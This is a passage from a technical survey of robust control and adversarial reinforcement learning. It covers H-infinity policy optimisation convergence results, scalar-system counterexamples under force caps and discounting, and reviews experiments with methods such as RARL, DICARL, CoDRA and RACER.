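Training is also easier to keep stable with the H-infinity norm than with the worst-case cost, because the norm tends to infinity as the gain approaches the edge of the stabilising set or becomes very large. Guo and Hu prove this assuming that Q and Ru are positive definite, some gain stabilises the system, and the disturbance acts directly on every state variable. Every gain whose H-infinity norm is no larger than the initial gain's is then at least some distance Δ₀ from the edge.

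From K = −4.6 in the scalar system, Δ₀ is about 0.82, and any step length below Δ₀ is safe. If the step lengths start below Δ₀ and shrink like 1/n, Goldstein's method keeps K stabilising and h converges to h*. This convergence is enough to repair K whenever a repair is possible, because h falls below 1 after finitely many steps if h* is below 1, and no controller can meet the requirement if h* is 1 or more.

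The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes, and it requires the smallest element of the Goldstein set, which is hard to compute. Gradient sampling approximates this element with gradients at random nearby gains, using more gains than K has entries. Guo and Hu prove that a version of this method also converges with probability one. They tested a related derivative-free method on eight random three-state systems, and it reached the global minimum in all of them. On another three-state system, they estimated the norm by power iteration, and the run stayed close to the model-based one when the estimates used enough samples.

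For a fixed δ, ‖F‖ provably falls to ε within a number of steps proportional to 1/(δε). But a small ‖F‖ does not imply that the H-infinity norm is nearly optimal, or even that there is a point with a small Clarke subgradient within δ of the current controller.

*Policy Optimization in Robust Control* (Watanabe, Liao and Zheng, 2025) analyses the ordinary subgradient method, which needs only one Clarke subgradient per step and is closer to the repair of Zhang and colleagues. The proof relies on weak convexity, which limits how strongly h can curve downwards. For a fixed level, there is a constant m such that h(K) + (m/2)‖K‖² is convex on every convex set of gains with norms below that level.

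A subgradient step can raise h however small it is, so the proof cannot track h directly. It tracks instead the minimum over M of

h(M) + (ρ/2)‖M − K‖².

When ρ is large enough, the best M is unique. After about ε⁻⁴ steps, some K in the run lies within ε/ρ of the corresponding M, which has a Clarke subgradient no larger than ε. The measure allows for this distance because a point beside a kink can be almost optimal and still have a steep slope. For example, the scalar norm at K = −5.99 is within 0.002 of its minimum, but its slope is 0.18.

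The rate assumes that h stays bounded throughout the run. Watanabe and colleagues observed this in their simulations but did not prove it, and the jump from K = −3.8 shows how a poorly chosen step can violate the assumption. For state feedback, they also prove that the smallest Clarke subgradient has size at least μ(h(K) − h*), where the positive constant μ depends on K.

*Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (Wang and Tang, 2026) bounds the gap h − h* itself, using only evaluations of the norm. Its outer loop approximately minimises the norm plus a quadratic penalty for moving far from the current K. The penalty makes each subproblem strongly convex, and an inner loop solves it with two-point gradient estimates. With nᵤ control inputs and nₓ state variables, about nᵤnₓε⁻³ evaluations bring the norm within ε of its minimum with high probability, ignoring logarithmic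 factors. The step sizes also keep K stabilising without a projection.

A repair only has to bring the unweighted norm below √Rw, so it does not need a small ε. In the scalar system, √Rw is 1.44 and the minimum norm is 0.91, so an ε of 0.53 is acceptable. If Rw falls to 1, the acceptable ε is only 0.088, and an ε⁻³ bound grows by a factor of about 220. When the model is unknown, each evaluation may also take many trajectories, which the bound does not count.

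Watanabe and colleagues, like Wang and Tang, also assume that the disturbance acts directly on every state variable. Many mechanical models violate this assumption, because a force changes the velocities at once but the positions only at the next step. The designer can get around this problem by adding a small fictitious disturbance to every state. Extra disturbances cannot lower the norm, so a gain that passes the test with them also passes without them. If the original problem has a robust gain, that gain remains robust when the added disturbance is small enough.

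### When the controller cannot see the full state

Descent on the norm can get stuck when the controller receives only some measurements of the state. A static output-feedback controller multiplies the current measurements by a fixed matrix, the gain. Watanabe and colleagues give a three-state example with two measurements in which the stabilising gains form two separate pieces. After a slight change to the system, the pieces join, but h then has a saddle point and at least one local minimum that is not global. In their simulations of the changed system, runs from two starting gains ended at different values of h. Their ε⁻⁴ rate still holds, but a run may approach one of these suboptimal stationary points.

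A dynamic controller has an internal state, which it can use to estimate what it does not measure. Different internal coordinates can describe the same controller, so changing the controller's parameters in some directions leaves the norm unchanged. Tang and Zheng proved in 2023 that, for controllers with as many internal variables as the system, every nondegenerate Clarke stationary point is globally optimal. Nondegenerate means roughly that the controller's exact norm can be proved with a suitable certificate.

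Soleymani and Jaillet (2026), in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, make this result quantitative in continuous time. They fix the internal coordinates and show that, on a compact convex part of the lifted set, the optimality gap is at most a constant times the smallest Clarke subgradient. They then derive a rate for a randomised Goldstein method, assuming that its controllers stay in that part of the set, which no one has proved for a specific algorithm. The bound also contains a term for how much the subgradients vary within distance δ. This term can stay large near a kink, where the best controller often lies.

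The corresponding problem with Gaussian noise instead of the worst-case disturbance is better understood. Zheng and Tang (2026) prove in *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* that every local minimum of this problem is global, although other stationary points can be suboptimal.

| Result | Controller | Guarantee | Steps or evaluations | Main condition on the run |
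|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Hu, exact Goldstein steps | State feedback | Goldstein subgradient of size at most ε | 1/(δε) | δ below Δ₀ |
| Guo and Hu, randomised steps | State feedback | The same, with high probability | 1/(δε³) | δ below Δ₀ |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Static output or state feedback | K within ε/ρ of a gain with a Clarke subgradient of at most ε | ε⁻⁴ | Norm stays bounded |
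| Wang and Tang | State feedback | Norm within ε of the minimum, with high probability | nᵤnₓε⁻³ | Small enough ε |
| Soleymani and Jaillet | Dynamic output feedback | Gap proportional to ε plus the variation term | 1/(δε³) | Controllers stay in a compact part of the lifted set |

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

### A smooth cost without a barrier

Once K is robust, a designer can use mixed H2/H-infinity control to lower a bound on its average cost while keeping the norm below a limit β. Pai and colleagues study this problem in continuous time. If the disturbance acts on every state and β exceeds the smallest attainable norm, the permitted gains form a connected set and every stationary point of the cost is a global minimum.

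The mixed cost is infinitely differentiable inside the robust set, so ordinary gradients suffice. But like the worst-case cost in the game, it stays finite at the boundary, so a descending method can leave the set. The H-infinity norm has kinks but also a barrier, which is a good reason to use the two in sequence. Minimising the norm can bring K into the robust set from any stabilising start, and minimising a smooth cost can then improve K, provided the update rule keeps K robust.

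If the average cost and the norm measure the same outputs, there is exactly one stationary point, the controller from the game's Riccati equation. If they measure different outputs, there may be none. In one scalar example from Pai and colleagues, the system is stable by itself and the average cost counts only control effort, so applying no control minimises it. The norm is then 1. If the limit is also 1, the permitted gains can get arbitrarily close to zero but can't reach it, so training would drift towards the boundary without converging inside the set. With a limit of 2, a gain of zero is allowed and optimal. Pai and colleagues prove more generally that a stationary point exists once the limit β is large enough.

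### What the game adds

The scalar system shows what the game still changes after an engineer has minimised the H-infinity norm, when training an adversary may seem unnecessary.

| Controller | K | Weighted norm | Cost without adversary | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | −4.60 | 1.33 | 36.7s | infinite |
| After two Goldstein steps | −5.00 | 0.97 | 32.6s | 40.9s |
| Minimum norm | −6.00 | 0.63 | 37.0s | 37.0s |
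| Game equilibrium | −5.50 | 0.75 | 32.9s | 34.0s |

The objection is correct if the only requirement is a limit on the norm. K = −5 already meets that limit, at a slightly lower ordinary cost than the equilibrium controller, and further descent would add any margin the engineer wants. Solving the game instead minimises the worst-case cost from a random initial state, reducing it from 40.9s to 34.0s. Minimising the norm cannot do this, because the norm is defined for a system that starts at rest and so leaves out the cost of bringing the state back to zero.

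Minimising the H-infinity norm directly still requires an adversary when the model is unknown, because power iteration searches for the worst disturbance. The learner must repeat this search for every perturbed gain. With either this method or the double loop, the learner must therefore be able to choose the disturbances it applies. The direct method can start from any stabilising K, whereas the double loop with the controller in the outer loop must start from a robust one. If A, B and C are known and the problem is of moderate size, neither method is necessary, because a semidefinite program can find a robust K and the Riccati equation gives the equilibrium.

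Solving the game with a larger Rw can also produce a robust starting gain. At K = −4.6 the unweighted norm is 1.91, so this gain is robust for any Rw above about 3.64. With Rw = 4, the double loop can start there and ends at about K = −5.35, whose unweighted norm is 1.15. Since this is below 1.44, the designer can restore Rw to 2.0736 and continue. A harder problem may take several rounds. Each round leaves room to lower Rw again, because the equilibrium controller's norm is always strictly below the level for which it was trained. The designer still has to estimate the norm to choose each new Rw, but does not have to minimise it.

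A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper pointed out that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. In a nonlinear system, the amplification can depend on the size of the disturbance, and the direct route can no longer use the formula over frequencies or the matrix inequality behind the convex lifting. Worst-case objectives also do not generally have such a favourable shape. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) gives counterexamples for robust Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions under uncertain dynamics.

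Game training, by contrast, needs only a simulator and two adjustable policies, and Pinto and colleagues used it on nonlinear walking and swimming robots. Its convergence proof doesn't cover such nonlinear systems, and a bad starting point can still cause problems. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, when a system is hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller, and an adversary that is too strong can make the final policy less robust.

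## Which conclusions survive bounded forces, discounting and nonlinear dynamics

Applying the LQ results to a neural network that controls a simulated robot requires four assumptions: (1) the robot's dynamics are nearly linear around some operating point; (2) the adversary is penalized for its disturbance; (3) costs are weighted equally at every step over an infinite horizon; and (4) both policies are linear and the learner has exact gradients. The first holds only for some motions, and deep adversarial training usually violates the other three.

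When an assumption fails, a convergence proof is weakened more than a counterexample, because the proof covers only problems that meet all its assumptions. The scalar counterexample already rules out a general guarantee for alternating training, but it doesn't show how often training fails.

Alternating training might still be safe whenever the designer caps the force and discounts future costs. The original counterexamples have neither feature, so they don't rule this out, and we have to redo them with both. We calculated the figures for the scalar system below directly from its equations; they are not published results.

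### Nearly linear dynamics

*Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* motivates studying LQ games by noting that linear models give approximate solutions to many nonlinear problems. This is reasonable for a smooth system near an equilibrium, because the linearization error shrinks faster than the state's distance from the equilibrium. However, it is hard to know how close the state must be for the approximation to be accurate enough.

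Suppose the true scalar system has an extra term of 0.1x³. The equilibrium controller K* tolerates an error of up to 0.77|x| in the next state, so without a disturbance the state shrinks if |x| starts below 2.78 and grows if it starts above. If the extra term is 10x³, the threshold for |x| falls to 0.28. Both systems have the same A, B and C, so the two can't be distinguished using those matrices alone.

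Van der Schaft (1992), in *L2-Gain Analysis of Nonlinear Systems and Nonlinear State Feedback H∞ Control*, proves a general version of this in continuous time. If some linear controller stabilises the linearised system and keeps its amplification of disturbances below γ, then some controller for the nonlinear system also achieves the level γ while the state stays in some neighbourhood of the operating point. The theorem does not specify the size of this neighbourhood, which can shrink to a single point as γ approaches the best level for the linearised system.

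Van der Schaft's example is the system ẋ = u + xd, where d is the disturbance. The disturbance has no effect at x = 0, so it drops out of the linearised system, and every positive γ looks attainable. For the nonlinear system, the equation that replaces the Riccati equation has a solution only for |x| < γ. With the linear controller u = −x, the corresponding equation has a solution only for |x| < 0.71γ. Under that controller, a constant disturbance of d = 2 makes the state grow exponentially from any nonzero starting point.

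Passing the linear robustness test gives only a local guarantee for the nonlinear system, but failing it rules out the guarantee. This is because if a smooth controller keeps the nonlinear system's amplification at or below γ, its linearisation does the same for the linearised system. The proof, which also works in discrete time, scales the disturbance down until the nonlinear system responds almost exactly as the linear one would. At K = −4.6 the unweighted norm is 1.91, so a smooth controller with that slope at the operating point cannot keep amplification at or below 1.44 in any smooth nonlinear system whose linearisation is the scalar system.

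The same reasoning applies to training. An adversary whose policy is steep enough at the operating point will destabilise that point in the nonlinear system too. Whether the state then diverges or settles into a bounded oscillation depends on the terms the linear model leaves out.

Of the five tasks that Pinto and colleagues used, the inverted pendulum fits the premise best. It has four state variables and an upright equilibrium, and the adversary pushes on the centre of the pendulum. In the hopping and walking tasks, the adversary pushes on feet that repeatedly strike the ground. The contact force appears abruptly at touchdown, so no single linear model describes the motion both just before and just after it. An engineer can linearise around a steady gait, but the matrices then change over the stride, so theorems for constant A, B and C do not apply directly.

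A fall takes the robot far outside any region where the linear analysis applies. Pinto and colleagues also start from random networks, which may not keep a robot upright, so early training may take place outside such a region too. Zhang and colleagues leave nonlinear systems to future work.

### A cap on force instead of a penalty

In standard RARL, the designer limits the adversary's force but does not penalize its use. A limit on total energy would be close to a penalty, because a Lagrange multiplier can often convert one into the other. A limit on the force at each step is different, because the adversary can apply the maximum force indefinitely.

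If K = −4.6 and |w| is at most W, the size of the next state is at most 0.63|x| + 0.15W, so a system that starts at rest never moves further than 0.15W/0.37 ≈ 0.41W from zero. An adversary whose gain exceeds 2.47 still makes the origin unstable, but once the force reaches its cap, the state settles at 0.41W. The controller's cost is at most 3.64W² per step. The cap therefore prevents the unbounded growth in the first counterexample, provided that the control itself is unlimited.

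The second counterexample also changes. Its controller started at K = −6.6 and later let the state grow because the adversary's penalty lowered J. Without a penalty, every stage cost is positive, so a growing state no longer lowers J. If the adversary is frozen at L = −2.56 and stays below its cap, the controller's best response is K ≈ −4.23, which stabilises the system even without the adversary.

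Training against an outdated attack still produces a poor controller, although the linear closed loop no longer diverges. The controller lies outside the original robust interval, and a steady push of size W holds the state at 0.74W, compared with 0.19W under K*.

Real motors also have limits, so suppose the control is at most U in size. The controller K = −4.6 needs a control of 4.6 × 0.41W ≈ 1.86W to hold the state against a steady push of W. If W exceeds about 0.54U, the motor cannot supply this much and the state keeps growing. Once the control has saturated, each step multiplies the excess by 2.7. If W = 0.6U and the system starts at rest, the control saturates after five steps, and the state is about 1.3U after ten.

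By then no controller can stabilize the system, even if the adversary stops. Without any input, |x| grows by 1.7|x| at each step, and the strongest possible control reduces it by only 0.45U, so once |x| exceeds about 0.26U, the state keeps growing under any control.

*Unstabilizability of Linear Unstable Systems with Input Limits* (Ma, 1991) shows that no controller can stabilise a strictly unstable linear system from every starting state if its actuators have limits. *Simultaneous external and internal stabilization of linear systems with input saturation*, by Wang, Saberi and colleagues, restates the classical condition for such stabilisation in discrete time, which is that some control can stabilise the unsaturated system and no eigenvalue of A exceeds 1 in absolute value. Meeting this condition does not protect a system against every bounded disturbance. The paper's continuous-time example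 is an undamped oscillator, which diverges under any controller if the disturbance is a large enough sine wave at the oscillator's own frequency.

The choice of gain still affects how much force the scalar system can withstand from rest.

| Controller | K | Weighted norm | Steady push that causes a runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, not robust | −4.60 | 1.33 | above 0.54U |
| LQR | −5.20 | 0.86 | above 0.82U |
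| Game equilibrium | −5.50 | 0.75 | above 0.94U |
| Minimum norm | −6.00 | 0.63 | above 1.11U |

Ranking the gains by norm gives the same order as ranking them by force, although the norm assumes a penalty and unlimited control. For these gains, the linear system's worst disturbance is a steady push, which also saturates the control. The match is looser for gains below −6, where the linear system's worst disturbance alternates in sign. Here, a controller trained in the penalised game carries over to the capped one, but the same can't be assumed for a robot with many joints.

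Above 1.11U, no controller that responds only to the state can prevent a runaway. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces bias the sampled trajectories and make learning unstable even before the task becomes impossible. Adversaries can also be too weak. According to *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on training humanoid robots, a zero-sum adversary may not keep improving, and the controller may then overfit to its weak attacks.

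The convergence proofs do not hold when a cap on the adversary's force replaces the penalty on it. The capped adversary's policy is no longer linear in the state, the stage cost loses its third term, and the Riccati equation on which the proofs depend no longer describes the game. The double loop may still converge under a cap, but its convergence theorem does not guarantee it.

### Discounted costs

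Pinto and colleagues define RARL as a discounted game, but their training objective is an undiscounted sum over a finite number of steps. Wu and colleagues still define RARL with an infinite discounted sum. Discounting multiplies the cost at time t by δᵗ, where δ is a number below 1, commonly 0.99. Because this shrinks distant costs, it might prevent the worst-case cost from becoming infinite.

To see what it does, rescale the state to x̃(t) = δ^{t/2} x(t), and rescale u and w in the same way. The stage cost is quadratic, so the factor δᵗ disappears into the new variables, and their total cost is undiscounted. They follow

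x̃(t+1) = √δ (A x̃(t) + B ũ(t) + C w̃(t)).

The discounted game is therefore an ordinary LQ game in which √δ multiplies A, B and C. The adversary has a finite and stabilising best response in the rescaled game exactly when

0.15√δ √(1 + K²) / (1.44(1 − √δ|2.7 + 0.45K|)) < 1.

At K = −4.6, this requires δ below about 0.80, which limits the effective horizon, 1/(1 − δ), to about five steps.

| Discount δ | Effective horizon | Weighted norm at K = −4.6 | Adversary's best response | True growth factor per step |
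|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 1.33 | none | – |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1.31 | none | – |
| 0.90 | 10 steps | 1.16 | none | – |
| 0.79 | 4.8 steps | 0.99 | 2.72 | 1.04 |
| 0.70 | 3.3 steps | 0.87 | 1.57 | 0.87 |

The usual discount factor of 0.99 changes little. The adversary can still raise the cost without limit, and training it for long enough still destabilises the system. The failure from K = −6.6 in the penalised game also persists. These new counterexamples refute the claim that ordinary discounting makes the alternating scheme safe.

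Discounting also hides the instability. At a discount factor of 0.99, the system becomes unstable when L passes 2.47, but the discounted cost stays finite until L reaches 2.50. At L = 2.48, the state grows by 0.2% per step while the cost is about 1,560s. In the row for δ = 0.79, the adversary has a well-defined best response, but the true state grows by 4% per step under it. The best response makes the true system unstable for any δ between about 0.78 and 0.80, and leaves it stable only when δ is below 0.78.

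The convergence proofs still hold under discounting, because the rescaled system is also an LQ game, but their conclusion is weaker. They guarantee only that the rescaled state shrinks, so the true state can grow by any factor below 1/√δ per step. For δ = 0.99, this allows growth of about 0.5% per step, or roughly 150-fold over a thousand steps. The scalar equilibrium is far from this limit. Its controller changes only from −5.496 to −5.487, and it stabilises the system when there is no adversary for any δ above about 0.33.

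With more state variables, an optimally controlled system can be unstable at intermediate discount factors but stable at lower and higher ones. De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give an example with two state variables and no adversary. The system's eigenvalues are 0.97 and −0.97, so it comes to rest without control. The optimal controller makes it unstable only when the discount factor is between 0.02 and 0.12.

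Such small discount factors are rare in practice, and the closed loop is always stable when δ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the system, and the available tests can require a much larger δ than necessary. In this example, the loop is stable for every δ above 0.12, but two tests based on the optimal cost certify stability only from 0.97 and 0.30 upwards. An engineer who knows A and B can compute the closed-loop eigenvalues instead. De Brusse and colleagues also show how to find a stabilising gain close to the optimal one when δ has to stay low.

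*Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under suitable conditions on the cost, the state of a nonlinear system with random noise keeps returning to a region around the target, and that moving the discount factor towards 1 strengthens this guarantee. This is a weaker property than convergence to zero. The guarantee applies to optimal inputs, which a trained network only approximates.

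Ending the game after a fixed number of steps does not help much either. In the finite-horizon calculation, K = −4.6 already has an infinite worst case in a seven-step game.

### Neural networks and estimated gradients

Pinto and colleagues gave each player a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. For their running task HalfCheetah, which has 17 state variables and six motors, such a controller has about 5,700 weights, while a linear gain would have 102 entries. The matrix equations behind the proofs no longer apply to such a controller, which matters more than the larger number of weights.

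The proof that every stationary point is an equilibrium relies on reducing two gradient equations to one Riccati equation, which is not possible with the gradients of a network. Training can therefore stop at a pair of policies where one player could still gain by making a large change, so a zero gradient does not show that the controller is robust.

The double loop also loses the certificate that keeps K robust. A single matrix P covers every state when the policies are linear, but a nonlinear controller needs a general function V(x) in place of x'Px, and the inequality has to hold separately at every state. A training step that helps in the states the robot has visited may violate the inequality elsewhere. For HalfCheetah, a grid with ten values per variable would have 10¹⁷ points, and checking them all would still leave the gaps between them unchecked.

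Pinto and colleagues trained both players with trust region policy optimization (TRPO). TRPO steps approximate the natural gradient and limit how much the distribution of actions changes, so they resemble the controller's step in the double loop. But the double-loop theorem limits the step through the matrix P̃, which includes the adversary's best reaction, and TRPO has no such term. The resemblance is a reason to try the method on a nonlinear task, but it does not guarantee stability.

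The double loop also needs the adversary's best response. A network trained by sampling may stop at a mediocre attack, and checking whether a stronger one exists is hard. Even with linear policies, the existing proofs for sampled policy gradients cover only games of fixed length, and the safety margin they rely on does not carry over to a network.

The counterexamples depend much less on linear policies. Linear adversaries can make the cost of K = −4.6 arbitrarily large in the penalised game, so any policy class that contains them can too. Giving the adversary a larger network therefore cannot make the worst case finite. It may change whether training finds the destructive policy, because gradient ascent on thousands of weights can get stuck where ascent on a single gain could not. Bounding the network's outputs caps the adversary again, and the runaway then depends on the limits of the motors.

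Some papers on deep adversarial training prove convergence, but for an idealised version of the method. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving policy against an adversary that generates dangerous trajectories for other road users. In the idealised game used for its proof, a penalty keeps the adversary's distribution close to a reference, and the players alternate soft updates, which favour better actions without always choosing the best one. These updates form a contraction, meaning that each round brings the players closer to the equilibrium by at least a fixed factor. This is consistent with the failures in the scalar system, where a player can face a problem with no finite solution, because a contraction argument has to rule out such problems. The proof does not show that two networks trained on a finite sample of simulated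 traffic will converge.

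## What experiments with deep adversarial training show

Pinto and colleagues reported that an adversary improves training stability. Many later papers start from the opposite claim, that adversarial training is unstable and needs a remedy. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* and Wu and colleagues both cite the LQ counterexamples of Zhang and colleagues to support this later claim. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the papers measure different kinds of stability.

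### What the papers measure

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers per task from different random seeds. On HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d, RARL gave a higher mean reward than training without an adversary. Rewards also varied less between seeds, so a single training run is less likely to produce a bad controller. The researchers then froze the finished controllers and trained new adversaries against them, and the RARL controllers again did better. But they measured the reward after a fixed amount of attack training, and a longer attack might have lowered it further.

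*UACER* (2025) measures stability within a single run. Every five iterations, it tests the controller without an adversary over a range of masses and friction coefficients, then averages the percentage drops in performance between consecutive tests. This detects when a controller improves and then gets worse. It is less reliable for detecting lost robustness, because without an adversary the non-robust scalar controller K = −4.6 performs slightly better than the robust K = −6.

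Falls are closer to the subject of the LQ analysis. Wu and colleagues plotted 50,000 training steps of a simulated walker under ordinary adversarial training. Many of the states had a low torso, poor uprightness and almost no forward speed, so the walker spent much of its training falling or already down. They compared this with their own method but not with adversary-free training, so the plot doesn't show how much of the falling the adversary caused.

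These measurements are consistent with each other, because RARL can improve the average run and still fail in some systems or above some level of force.

### A test of closed-loop stability

*Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) comes closest to testing the LQ prediction directly. Its systems are linear, or linear with a bound on the linearisation error, and the disturbance may grow in proportion to the state and control. The small-gain theorem covers this kind of disturbance, which, unlike a force with a fixed cap, can make a stable linear closed loop diverge.

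After training, the experimenters generated a separate harmful disturbance for each controller. The table gives each controller's average loss under its disturbance. "Unstable" means the loss was orders of magnitude larger than for other methods.

| System | Ordinary training (PPO) | RARL | Robust linear controller | Network with projection (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, disturbance limited by state | unstable | unstable | 1,009 | 2,321 |
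| Synthetic, disturbance limited by state and control | unstable | unstable | 1,900 | 1,669 |
| Cart-pole | 172.1 | 41.2 | 42.2 | 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | 137.6 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 26.5 |
| Microgrid | unstable | 2.17 | 0.99 | 8.91 |

RARL did better than ordinary training on the last three systems and failed on both synthetic ones. Its controllers also often became unstable under the test disturbances during training. This is good evidence that RARL can produce controllers that are not robustly stabilising, even when a robust linear controller exists. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, because it did not check whether the RARL controller was robust at the start or which player's turn made it worse.

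The ordinary PPO policy combined a robust linear gain with a neural network, but it still became unstable under the test disturbances very early in training. The untrained network may have made the policy less robust immediately, or training may have moved the policy away from the robust gain. Ordinary LQR training can also move a policy away from a robust gain, as it does in the scalar system at Rw = 1.

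The method in the last column of the table is proven to keep the system stable with any network, trained or not. It first computes a matrix P from the known dynamics and disturbance bounds. At every step it then replaces the network's action with the nearest one for which x'Px decreases under every permitted disturbance. The LQ counterpart is the certificate that keeps K robust in the double loop, but here a projection enforces the condition at each state. The designer must know A, B and the bounds, and on the cart-pole and quadrotor the bounds hold only in a region around the equilibrium.

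### Bounding the gain

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* calls its method DICARL. It trains a third network, F, to play the part of x'Px, and asks that on average

F(next state) − F(current state) ≤ ½(λ²‖w‖ − ‖r‖),

where r is the reward and λ is the permitted gain. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of any violation from both players' objectives. The LQ counterpart is a bound on the H-infinity norm.

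The experimenters trained on four simulated robots with their normal masses, then tested them with 100 combinations of masses for two body parts. The score is the number of combinations in which the robot failed in fewer than 2% of episodes.

| Task | Ordinary training (PPO) | RARL | DICARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 59.2 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| Double pendulum | 36.3 | 40.6 | 44.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 66.7 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
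| Hopper | 14.6 | 20.4 | 38.4 |

In a paper that aimed to fix RARL's instability, RARL outperformed ordinary training on all four tasks. The instability appeared when the experimenters raised the adversary's force limit from 1.3 to 5.8. On both pendulum tasks, RARL's score fell rapidly beyond a certain force, while DICARL tolerated stronger adversaries. On HalfCheetah the limit made no significant difference, and on Hopper both methods' scores fluctuated.

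This is roughly what the capped scalar system predicts. A pendulum falls by itself, so a strong enough push can overwhelm a motor of limited strength, while HalfCheetah is hard to knock over. A simpler explanation is that a controller learns little from episodes that end in an immediate fall. DICARL's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because its constraint also restrains the adversary, which may never use its full force.

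The paper proves that its inequality is sufficient for a gain of at most λ, but the proof does not cover the trained networks because it requires F to be nonnegative. The algorithm fits F to the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average. Advantages average zero over the policy's own actions, so some must be negative unless all are zero. Using reward as the output is also odd. In H-infinity control the output is a cost that should return to zero, whereas a robot that runs well earns reward at every step even without a disturbance, so it would violate the gain bound however robust it was.

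DICARL also flew a real quadcopter with payloads of up to 98.68 g. Its tracking error was smaller than that of a conventional controller in pitch and roll (0.22 against 0.36, and 0.12 against 0.32) and larger in yaw (0.07 against 0.05). This is encouraging for transfer, but the flight tests did not include a RARL controller, so they don't show whether the constraint was responsible.

### Pricing the disturbance

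*Taming the Adversary* introduces CoDRA, which changes the adversary's objective instead. Let V be the accumulated cost of state and control, and G the accumulated squared disturbance. The adversary maximises V/G, and to do this it follows the gradient of log V − log G. Multiplied by V, that gradient is

∇V − (V/G)∇G.

An adversary in the LQ game follows ∇V − Rw∇G. CoDRA therefore acts like a disturbance penalty whose price is always the current ratio. (An earlier method by the same researchers used an explicit quadratic penalty and adapted its weight during training.)

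In the scalar system with linear gains, this penalty, V/G, is (1 + K²)/L². At K = −4.6 it falls from 22.16 at L = 1 to 3.64 at the edge of stability, L = 2.47. The latter value is exactly the penalty above which K = −4.6 becomes robustly stabilising. The penalty is higher everywhere inside the stable range, so the adversary has no reason to approach the edge. However, it also gains by reducing L to zero, which would leave the controller with ordinary LQR training. The real algorithm is less extreme because it adds 1 to the denominators for numerical safety, and because a network can apply a steady push at x = 0, which a linear gain cannot.

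The experimenters trained each method with 20 seeds on a single and a double pendulum. They then removed the adversary and applied a constant sideways force. The double-pendulum costs were as follows.

| Test | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| No force | 0.08 | 0.91 (random force in training) |
| Force 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random force in training) |
| Force 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| Force 6, above the training limit of 5 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |
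| Heavy upper link, light lower link | 6.17 | 1.65 (adversary sometimes replaces the action) |

At force 4, CoDRA fell in 8% of episodes, while the five methods in the main comparison fell in 54% to 100%. At force 6, CoDRA fell in 78%. It had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of link masses, but its average cost over all nine did not differ significantly from that of training with random forces.

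CoDRA helped little on the single pendulum. Its cost was higher than RARL's both without a force (1.91 against 0.59) and under force 6 (34.1 against 28.5), though neither difference was significant. The experimenters suggest that the method helps most where an unrestrained adversary does the most damage, and a fall ends the episode only in the double-pendulum task. This explanation is plausible, but the two tasks differ in several ways, so comparing them can't establish it.

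The comparison with RARL also changes the update schedule along with the objective. CoDRA updates both players at every time step, while the RARL baseline alternates between them in blocks of ten episodes. According to the LQ analysis, this difference could matter by itself. The paper proves no robustness guarantee, calls its analogy with the H-infinity norm motivational, and says that its force test is not a worst case.

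### Sparing a robot that is about to fall

Wu and colleagues' method, RACER, penalises the adversary for states in which the robot is at risk, such as a low torso or a steep pitch. On the Walker-Run task, weakening the attack in high-risk states gave higher returns and less variation than leaving it unchanged, and strengthening it severely destabilised training. The comparison used one task and five seeds, but few experiments vary the adversary's behaviour near failure so directly.

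In LQ terms, the risk penalty lowers the state cost Q only in the adversary's objective. At K = −4.6, the adversary gains a net 9.5x² per step at the edge of stability, so an extra penalty of more than 9.5x² would give it a finite best response. RACER's penalties on height, pitch and speed grow only linearly beyond a threshold. That would not be enough in the LQ game, but it may be in a simulator with bounded rewards. The penalty also makes the game general-sum, so the zero-sum convergence proofs would not apply even to a linear version. Wu and colleagues give no proofs about convergence or robustness.

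RACER also penalises disagreement between the two networks that estimate the value of each action. This addresses a source of instability that the exact LQ game doesn't have. Removing either this penalty or the risk penalty lowered performance, so the risk penalty alone doesn't explain the final results.

For their final test, Wu and colleagues froze each controller and trained a new adversary against it. RACER had the highest average on all four tasks, but the margins were small compared with the spread:

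| Task | RARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

With five seeds, the Walker difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. Wu and colleagues also limited the adversary's force in sensitive environments to prevent a complete collapse, setting the limit at 0.005 on the cart-pole, compared with 1.0 elsewhere. This is sensible for training a robot, but it removes the cases where the LQ failure would be easiest to see.

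A curriculum is another way to restrain the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) adds a reward for random behaviour to both players' objectives and adjusts how rationally the adversary plays, so the game becomes harder during training. This resembles solving the LQ game with a large Rw and then lowering Rw.

### An aircraft that needed longer training

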